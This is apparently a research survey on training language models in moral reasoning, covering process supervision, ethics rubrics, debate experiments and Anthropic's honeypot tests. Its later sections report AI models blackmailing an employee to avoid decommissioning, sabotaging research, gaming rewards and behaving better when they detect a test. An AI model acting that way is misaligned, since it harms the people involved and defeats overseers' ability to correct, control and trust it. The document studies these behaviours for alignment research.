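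iAfrica reports that a draft of the results described the AI comments as three to six times more persuasive than people's, judging by how often they earned deltas. That figure needs caution. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 observations after excluding posts that later disappeared. If posters who felt misled or annoyed were more likely to delete their posts, the exclusions would make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

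The team falsely told the AI that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers said that asking for consent beforehand would have been impractical, and the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by that approval but said the lead researcher had received a warning. The team later decided not to publish.

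In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that study participants are providing a service, so researchers have to tell them about possible risks, even small ones. Tan and colleagues had also used posts that people wrote for other purposes, but they studied past public discussions, whereas the Zurich team tried to change people's opinions.

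Consent becomes more important as the data improve, because a dataset that separates the effect of an argument from the influence of its reader has to include what each reader believed beforehand, and perhaps their religion and personality. A model can infer some of this even if nobody asks readers for it. In *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, the profiles the model learned from readers' reactions to debates corresponded to their political affiliation.

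Researchers could tell participants in advance that an AI wrote some of the arguments and that some contain mistakes, without saying which. Participants would probably then read more critically than people do on Reddit, so the study wouldn't show accurately how easily an AI can persuade someone who is off guard. But a developer who wants a model to learn from careful judgements would have good reason to prefer these readers.

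## Grading steps of reasoning in mathematics and in ethics

Most of the records described so far contain a single grade for each argument. Process supervision, which grades every step, has worked well in mathematics. Before a developer can use it for ethics, graders have to agree on what makes a step in a moral argument good.

### Right answers from faulty working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision, using school word problems with whole-number answers. Some versions of the model learned only from whether their final answers were right, and others learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The researchers also trained two reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem, one with labels on final answers and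 the other with labels on steps.

To label steps, people compared each attempt with a correct solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every later one as incorrect, which produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 attempts.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose an attempt | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
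|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Feedback on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but feedback on answers led to more faulty working. The figures for working are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the first row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9 per cent of solutions, while at least one did in 31.7 per cent. The problems were school word problems, and the raters could see the correct solution.

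More surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers chose solutions almost as sound as those chosen by the model trained on steps. Its scores matched the step labels better than the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. A likely explanation is that faulty reasoning seldom produces the right whole number.

A correct moral verdict is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct numerical answer, because it is easier to reach by luck. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and always reach the right answer. If the unsound solutions reach it by luck one time in 100, a right answer has a 99 per cent chance of resting on sound reasoning. If there are only two possible answers, as with whether a nurse's lie was wrong, and unsound solutions reach the right one half the time, the chance falls to 67 per cent.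 Feedback on steps could therefore add more in ethics than in mathematics, provided that somebody can supply it.

### From human labels to automatic ones

*LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs, credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with scaling up process supervision. Working at OpenAI, they collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to harder mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these labels chose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, and its choice was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and about 70 per cent for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which may explain part of the gap, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that controlled for this.

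Paying people for so many labels is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate them. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer:

score(step) = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75 without anyone having to read it. Scoring the hospice case this way would be circular, because a developer would first have to decide whether the lie is wrong. If the developer decided that it is, the step "the truth would frighten him" would score low just because it tends to lead to the other verdict. The step labels would therefore add no information beyond the developer's verdict.

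### The turn to checkable answers

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason well without any feedback on its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training in which simple rules checked whether an answer was correct and in the required format. For each problem, the model produced 16 answers, and the training compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

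advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers score 1 and the others score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek avoided reward models, including those that score steps, for reasoning tasks because it had found that large-scale training leads to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of getting better at the task. Retraining reward models to prevent this would also have been expensive and complicated. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also dropped step-level rewards because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.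 Both difficulties are greater in ethics.

No rule can check whether a reply is safe, so DeepSeek used reward models for that. Its safety model learned from verdicts, on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Researchers in 2026 still use step-level methods, mainly where they can check a step against something firmer than opinion. *LeanPRM* bases its step labels on Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and *BioPRM* (2026) checks whether the steps of a biological protocol are consistent. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research still concentrates on formal reasoning. Other recent papers question the use of learned step graders. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on these graders'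 scores can exploit the graders' errors, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the graders with programmed checks.

### A five-step argument about the nurse

No programmed check exists for the planning argument, but graders could still agree about much of it.

| Step | What a grader would judge | Likely agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The man has only a few days to live | The facts of the case | Almost complete |
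| 2. If he expects to be home by spring, he probably won't say his goodbyes | Evidence about dying patients | Good, if there is evidence |
| 3. Losing that chance counts against the lie | Relevance | Good |
| 4. It counts for more than the comfort the lie would bring | Weight | Poor |
| 5. So the nurse should not say yes | Whether this follows from steps 1 to 4 | Good |

Whether graders agree about step 5 depends on their instructions. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics, counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error. Under that rule, a grader who rejected step 4 would also have to reject step 5, even though it follows from the earlier steps. It would be better to ask graders whether each step follows if the earlier ones are true.

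Step 4 needs a different kind of mark. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classifies each step as verified, flawed or open, and the checker must identify a specific flaw to mark a step as flawed. Two people who disagree about mercy could both mark step 4 as open, since neither can show that the other has made a mistake.

Combining these marks into a single score could also reward an argument for leaving out its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. If the five steps had probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, the argument would score 0.38. Leaving out step 4 would raise the score to 0.76, unless the grader noticed that the conclusion no longer followed. A model trained this way could learn to list considerations without saying which matters more, so the nurse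 would still not know what to do.

### Rubrics written by philosophers

*MOREBENCH* has graders use a rubric, a list of points that a good response should include or avoid whatever its conclusion, instead of judging whether each step is correct. The 53 experts who wrote the rubrics had backgrounds in moral philosophy, and about two-thirds had doctorates. In 59 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios, a model advises someone, and in the rest, an AI must itself decide what to do.

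Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, which a second expert reviewed. They cover whether the response identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how it weighs one consideration against another, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. In effect, a response earns the weight, ignoring signs, of each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns.

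An invented rubric for the hospice case might give +3 for noticing that the man asked the question himself, +2 for considering what he could do with his last days, +2 for explaining how to weigh this against his fear, and −3 for suggesting that the nurse sedate him to stop him asking. If avoiding the sedation suggestion earns 3 points, a response that omits only the weighing scores (3 + 2 + 3)/10, or 80 per cent, even though it doesn't address the hardest part of the question.

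Experts applied the rubrics fairly consistently. When two of them judged whether responses met each criterion, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75, compared with 0.12 for the crowdworkers who rated IBM's arguments. The contested decisions come earlier, when someone chooses the criteria and their weights, so this consistency doesn't mean that philosophers agree about ethics.

The rubrics also passed a test of fairness, in which experts wrote good analyses reaching opposite conclusions on 30 scenarios. The two sets earned almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. Grading by verdict would have marked one side wrong every time. Both sets fell well short of the maximum of 1, so the rubrics covered more than a good 500-word analysis usually contained.

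The benchmark's main results come from grading the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. In the detailed results, the models satisfied an average of 81 per cent of the criteria about harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5 per cent. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, probably because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. Once the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of five families. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because only a summary of the reasoning is available for many commercial models.

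The moral reasoning scores correlated only weakly with the models' results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference, with correlations from −0.245 to 0.216. *MOREBENCH* concludes that these abilities do not predict moral reasoning, which would mean that developers can't expect rewards for checkable answers to improve it. But with only 14 models, the evidence is too weak to rule out a substantial link, since the highest correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.36 and 0.67.

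### A dispute over the criteria

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the low scores are due more to the rubrics than to the models. The experts were instructed to include only what most good responses would contain. GPT-5.4 checked the 11,450 public criteria against that rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models' final responses then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

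This criticism is fair for criteria that demand one philosopher's line of argument, but the rewritten rubrics may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on them, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so either the two models reason about ethics equally well or the rubrics no longer distinguish between them.

Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics, as the experts had. GPT-5.4's rubrics covered 88 per cent of what the experts had included, and those of the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86 per cent. Yet LLaMA's responses to the dilemmas scored only 53.5. The model could apparently list what matters in a case without using most of it in its analysis. Zhu and Lazar accept that such rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation fits the reasoning before it.

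Both versions have drawbacks for training. A model rewarded on the original criteria might learn the habits of particular philosophers, while one rewarded on the broader criteria might learn to mention everything briefly, as students do when they don't know which points will earn marks.

### Rewarding the words of a theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for moral reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 dilemmas on which people had disagreed, using each of three theories: utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which emphasises duties; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. They then trained a separate version of Qwen3-4B for each theory, with Claude's choices as the target answers.

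An and Du used DeepSeek's method of comparing answers within a group, with four answers for each dilemma. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the option that Claude had matched to the theory and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each different keyword associated with the theory. They capped these keyword points at 2 so that keywords could not make up for the wrong choice.

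The limit works for that purpose, but comparing answers within groups creates another problem. Suppose all four answers choose correctly and contain none, two, four and seven keywords. Their rewards are 3, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and their advantages are about −1.28, −0.47, 0.34 and 1.42. Because the choices are identical, only the vocabulary affects what the model learns. An answer that repeats "duty", "obligation" and "rights" would earn a higher reward than one that explains in plain words why the nurse shouldn't deceive the man.

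An and Du trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50 others. They measured success with an alignment score:

score(theory) = exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s′/τ)

Here s is the share of a theory's preferred options that the model chose, s′ is the same share for each theory, and τ is a constant that controls how much the formula magnifies differences between the shares. Training on utilitarianism raised the model's score for that theory from 0.207 to 0.964, and training on deontology raised its score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not raise its score for virtue ethics, which started at 0.586.

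The formula makes these gains look larger than they are. Since s can't exceed 1, the utilitarian result is possible only if τ is below about 0.24. At that value, the deontological version's lead of 0.657 to 0.265 over utilitarianism is a difference of at most 0.21 in s. The researchers also reported each version's best test score from any point in training, and the deontological version got worse after its peak.

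The utilitarian model changed its choices on dilemmas outside its training data. But An and Du did not train a version without the keyword reward, so it is unclear whether rewarding the reasoning helped. Experiments that compare explained reasons with bare verdicts are better suited to that question. The training also used no human judgements of arguments.

### Whether the explanation drives the choice

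Models use the language of high principle even without a reward for keywords. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six dilemmas, including one about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Other models sorted more than 600 responses into Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. About 86 per cent fell into the two highest stages, which appeal to social contracts or universal principles, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people. The stage hardly varied between dilemmas, and asking the models to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

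Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models to sound morally mature. They also found that a few models gave high-stage explanations for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same choice can be defended with reasoning from any stage. Lind's test, for example, includes arguments of every Kohlberg type on both sides of a dilemma. Overall, the models' explanations and choices were quite strongly associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

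An association can't show that the explanation produced the choice, since a model could settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, as people sometimes do. Rewarding visible reasoning can make it look better without making it a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. To test whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers could delete the step about planning, let the model continue from there, and see whether its advice to the nurse changes.

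Consistency isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning either. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason in four steps, and another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed between steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 80 per cent expected if theories were chosen at random. The leading theory at a step most often had only about 35 points, so a modest shift could put another theory ahead. In a separate experiment, six models agreed with the datasets' verdicts 60.8 per cent of the time when they reasoned in steps and could combine theories, but only 53.4 per cent when they had to keep to one. A developer who penalised every change of theory might therefore make a model's judgements worse.

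### The facsimile problem

A model could pass all these tests by reproducing the kind of moral discussion it has read, without understanding the reasoning. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They want evidence of moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the capacity to produce acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons.

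The practical worry about imitation is that it will fail in unfamiliar cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's co-authors works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. If an imitation gave good advice in every possible case, a nurse might not care how it worked. The roadmap argues that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably on a large scale.

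Familiar dilemmas are poor tests because a model may have read hundreds of discussions of them. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models generally reasoned better than non-expert people about dilemmas from earlier studies. But several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios in which many irrelevant details surrounded the morally relevant facts.

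Haas and colleagues recommend tests that expose imitation as well as tests that look for signs of competence. For the hospice case, researchers could write one version in which the man has already told the staff that he doesn't want to know how long he has left, and another that changes only the weather. The first change should affect the model's reasoning and its advice, and the second should affect neither. A model that gives the same speech about honesty and autonomy in both versions is probably imitating moral reasoning.

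## Training experiments that compare explained reasons with bare verdicts

A model that talks well about ethics may still behave badly when misconduct would help it reach a goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether a model's conduct improves more when its training examples explain the right choice as well as showing it. Examples with fuller ethical reasoning worked much better. This is the closest comparison so far of explained reasons with bare verdicts, although a model rather than a person wrote the reasons.

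### Opportunities to misbehave

Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct with three honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. The model can blackmail him or accept the decision. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time on average.

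Models that chose blackmail often gave reasons for it. One called it an "ethical gray area" but decided that its goal of serving American interests mattered more. Giving reasons therefore doesn't prevent misconduct, and any benefit from training on reasons must depend on which reasons are used.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly. Training Sonnet 4 on these reduced its misconduct only to 15 per cent.

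The researchers then generated new transcripts after adding an instruction to the prompt. The most effective version told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so that the model learned only from the responses. The assistant behaved properly in these transcripts too, but it discussed its ethical obligations more. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

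### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A model trained on scenarios that resemble its tests may learn to behave well only in those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could typically achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. For example, the nurse might ask whether she may ignore the hospice's policy on honesty for the dying man's sake.

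In an example the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why engineers, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

The researchers produced these conversations in six steps:

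1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem that has fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude improve the prompt, for instance by making the user sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a reply, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
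6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to fit it as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of this advice, roughly 2.3 million words, worked as well as a set of honeypot transcripts about 28 times larger.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Proper conduct | 30 million | 15% |
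| Proper conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Proper conduct with more ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Advice to users, without step 6 | not given | 19% |

Leaving out step 4 made no clear difference. Without step 6, the training achieved almost nothing.

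The lessons in the advice conversations apply to the blackmail scenario, even though the conversations don't resemble it. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers first told Claude they were worried that it might be willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They then asked Claude which principles in the constitution were relevant.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on honeypots, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Those two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison between the experimental models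 is better evidence.

### Better reasons or better replies

The transcripts written without the extra instruction also gave some ethical reasons. In a published example, an assistant that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The experiment therefore compared a little ethical reasoning with a lot, rather than with bare verdicts. The instruction may also have changed what the assistant did. In an example written with it, the assistant plans to document an unfair decision and object through the proper channels. A model could learn from this what to do instead of cheating, even if it doesn't learn why cheating is wrong.

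The results for step 6 raise a similar problem. The replies presumably contained reasons before Claude rewrote them, since someone who asks for advice usually gets an explanation. Yet training on the original replies left misconduct at 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, made the advice more cautious or brought it closer to Anthropic's rules.

Obedience to those rules could explain much of the improvement. The reply about the power grid leaves an important decision to the people responsible for it. A model that had learned only to do that would let Kyle switch it off, and so pass the test without weighing anything. Researchers could check this by training one model on replies that follow the constitution without explaining why, and another on replies that explain equally well why a different rule is better. If misconduct fell only in the first model, the content of the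 rules would matter more than the explanations.

OpenAI found that training a model to behave beneficially in one domain improved its alignment in unrelated ones. In one example, a user asks about a supposed trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease, and the model withdraws a claim it can't verify. Kutasov and colleagues' advice may have worked partly through this kind of transfer, by giving the model many examples of careful behaviour.

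A model may also behave well because it has recognised a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misconduct in Anthropic's alignment tests unexpectedly fell to zero. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Training on honeypots may have taught it what tests look like.

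Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that training can't have included a description of it. But a model can still treat a new scenario as suspicious, and thousands of similar scenarios would give it practice at doing so. This objection applies less to the advice conversations, in which the AI never gets an opportunity to misbehave.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

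Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution directly to a model that had so far learned only to predict text. They trained it on documents written by Claude, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of documents that emphasised the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

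The stories described the characters' thinking so that readers could follow the reasons for their actions. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the researchers didn't aim them at the honeypots. But they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

That would fit their explanation of the original misconduct, which is that Claude treated the honeypots as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do. In the research test, misconduct was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on explanations may therefore help mainly by showing the model what kind of character to be. A sincere but weak argument against blackmail might then work as well as a strong one, and a developer who had paid thousands of people to tell the two apart would have gained little from it.

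OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a similar experiment with much weaker results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, and a second copy on 230,000 in which AIs choose the wrong one. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Both copies, and one trained on neither set, then had further training in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

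On most of the chat tests, the copy that had read about good conduct and the copy that had read about bad conduct performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. The copy that had read about bad conduct did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

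The reasons in those documents seem to have had little effect of their own. The researchers suggest that both sets may have made the model more alert to misconduct by AIs, or better at recognising tests. In a version of the blackmail scenario, the copy that had read about good conduct behaved better, one of the few differences and one that favours Anthropic's approach. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, and its documents covered a narrow range of fictional scenarios, whereas Anthropic's described a whole character and the principles behind it.

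Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, has since written in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is about alignment training in general, so it doesn't show that reasons are no better than verdicts, but it reduces confidence in the results from three honeypots and one automated assessment.

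### Reasoning from written rules

In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to reason from a written specification. The paper starts from the problem that the same verdicts can fit more than one rule, so a model that learns from them may misjudge borderline cases.

The researchers start with a model that can reason at length but has had no safety training. They give it the rules relevant to each request and record its reasoning and answer. They then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being given them. In a final stage, a reward model with access to the rules scores the answers. People don't have to label any of the answers or reasoning.

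In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, applies the rule against helping people break the law and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained in this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. But o1 also reasoned before answering, while GPT-4o did not, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the rules and the reasons contributed.

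Models could also learn to write reasoning for show. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to a history teacher who made pupils write a graded reflection on how they had done their homework. They all claimed to have sought out original sources, when they had used Wikipedia. OpenAI tried to avoid this by judging the reasoning only when selecting examples for the earlier stage of training, and not rewarding it in the final stage. The essay adds that current models need their written reasoning to think well, so it can't be entirely for show. That need may be shrinking, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

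Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained weaker models on stronger models' safety reasoning, using seven teacher models and six student models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, and those answers often contained safety reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had produced a harmful answer.

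The harmful answers had something in common. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's internal state at the end of an answer (h₁) with the state of the same model before its safety training (h₀):

similarity = (h₁ · h₀) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₀‖)

A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. Harmful answers tended to have higher values, which suggests that they came from habits the training had not changed. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks. It also reduced test scores by about 8 per cent in mathematics and 11 per cent in general knowledge. The original models would rarely have refused by citing a policy, so the method may work partly by picking the answers that look most like refusals.

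Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on more elaborate reasoning did. If a short explanation is enough, the benefit may come from reminding the model of a rule.

The request about untraceable payments is easy to decide once the model remembers the rule. The nurse already knows the rule about honesty and wants to know whether mercy is a good enough reason to break it, so reminding the model of the rule would not help her much. Success at applying a company's policies is therefore only weak evidence that a model could learn to answer her.

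### Moral labels without people

A developer might not need human reasons or human verdicts if the model already knows what people think. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had four models label moral cases themselves, before any training to act as chatbots. The method looks for the set of labels that the model finds most coherent:

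score = α × Σ log P(label | case, all the other labelled cases) − number of contradictions

The constant α weights predictability against consistency. Suppose a case involves feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, and the labels on the other cases lead the model to give "wrong" a 90 per cent probability. That label adds log 0.9, or about −0.11, to the sum. "Acceptable" would add log 0.1, or about −2.30, so the method will choose "wrong" unless the other label makes the rest of the set much easier to predict. The search starts with a few random labels and keeps adding and changing them. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

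The labels matched people's at least 81 per cent of the time on a sample of the judgements used to train Delphi. The method raised one model's accuracy from 67 to 96 per cent on everyday cases from the ETHICS dataset. Models fine-tuned on these labels did about as well as those fine-tuned on human labels, and sometimes slightly better.

Alizadeh and colleagues also trained two reward models, one starting from 4,000 of the machine-made labels and the other using human labels. The first model was nearly as accurate as the second, at 71 to 75 per cent, and a chatbot trained with it won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against a chatbot trained with the human-label model. The machine-made labels were also less prejudiced. When asked whether different groups of people have various human rights, the method made errors in 4.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent for ordinary chatbots.

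This seriously weakens the case for collecting more verdicts on everyday cases, because the models could apparently produce most of them unaided. It does less to weaken the case for collecting argument evaluations. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with human verdicts, and ETHICS leaves out the cases on which people disagreed. A coherent set of labels can also be wrong, and the models may have read some of the test cases, since both datasets were public before the models were trained.

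The method did worst on the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, where one model improved only from 49 to 60 per cent. Each question in that part involves choosing the more pleasant of two events, such as a game of hide-and-seek that makes a small brother giggle or one that tires him out for a nap. The answers depend at least as much on taste as on moral reasoning, though Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of weighing consequences.

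A model can also behave badly despite having learned the accepted verdict. The model that chose to blackmail Kyle had noted that others could consider its plan blackmail. Training it on more labels that mark blackmail as wrong would probably have added no new information, which may be why examples of fuller ethical reasoning helped more.

### An experiment with human evaluations

None of these experiments trained a model on how people judge arguments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude wrote the reasons and revised them to agree with a document Anthropic wrote. Nobody asked the nurse, or anyone else, whether a reason supported its conclusion. The results therefore give more support to the claim that explanations can improve training than to the claim that human evaluations of those explanations would.

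A developer could test this by collecting cases like the hospice one and asking people to rate several arguments for each verdict, then training four copies of a model on the same cases and verdicts. The first copy would get nothing else. The second would also get arguments that people on both sides had rated highly, and the third would get arguments that those people had rated poorly but that support the same verdicts. The fourth would get neutral text of the same length as the arguments, such as a description of the hospice.

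If explanations improved conduct on unfamiliar cases regardless of their quality, the copies trained on good and poor arguments would do about equally well, and the money spent on ratings would have been wasted. If the copy trained on highly rated arguments did better, people's evaluations would have added something beyond the verdicts and the mere presence of reasons.

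## Debate experiments and the risk of learning what persuades

If a developer rewards a model for arguments that people rate highly, the model can earn the reward with either a good argument or a bad one that people like. Irving and Askell hoped that debate would make honesty the easier way to win, because an opponent can point out the flaws in a dishonest argument. Researchers have since shown debates to hundreds of human judges and trained models to win them. Debates often help judges, but judges also respond to style, and models trained to please a judge learn to exploit this.

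### Debates about questions with known answers

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge arguments about science and technology. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on 10 subjects that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest.

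In the main experiment, each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison experiment, a single advocate argued for either the true statement or the false one, and the judge could ask it questions.

| Judge | What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
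| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point rise in the first row is statistically significant, but it slightly overstates the benefit of the debates. The judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made them doubt themselves would also have raised their score. Their final score, apparently 53 of 92 judges correct, is not clearly better than guessing. However, another group read debates in the same way before a group discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, which makes it more likely that the debates themselves helped.

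Carro and colleagues got the best results from weighted voting, which combined the answers people had already given and counted confident judges more heavily. Confidence was a reasonable guide, since judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent after groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes. These conversations were very short compared with a weekend-long deliberative poll.

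Among the model judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and badly misled Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with debate, but the decline could be due to chance. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to gain from a debate than people did.

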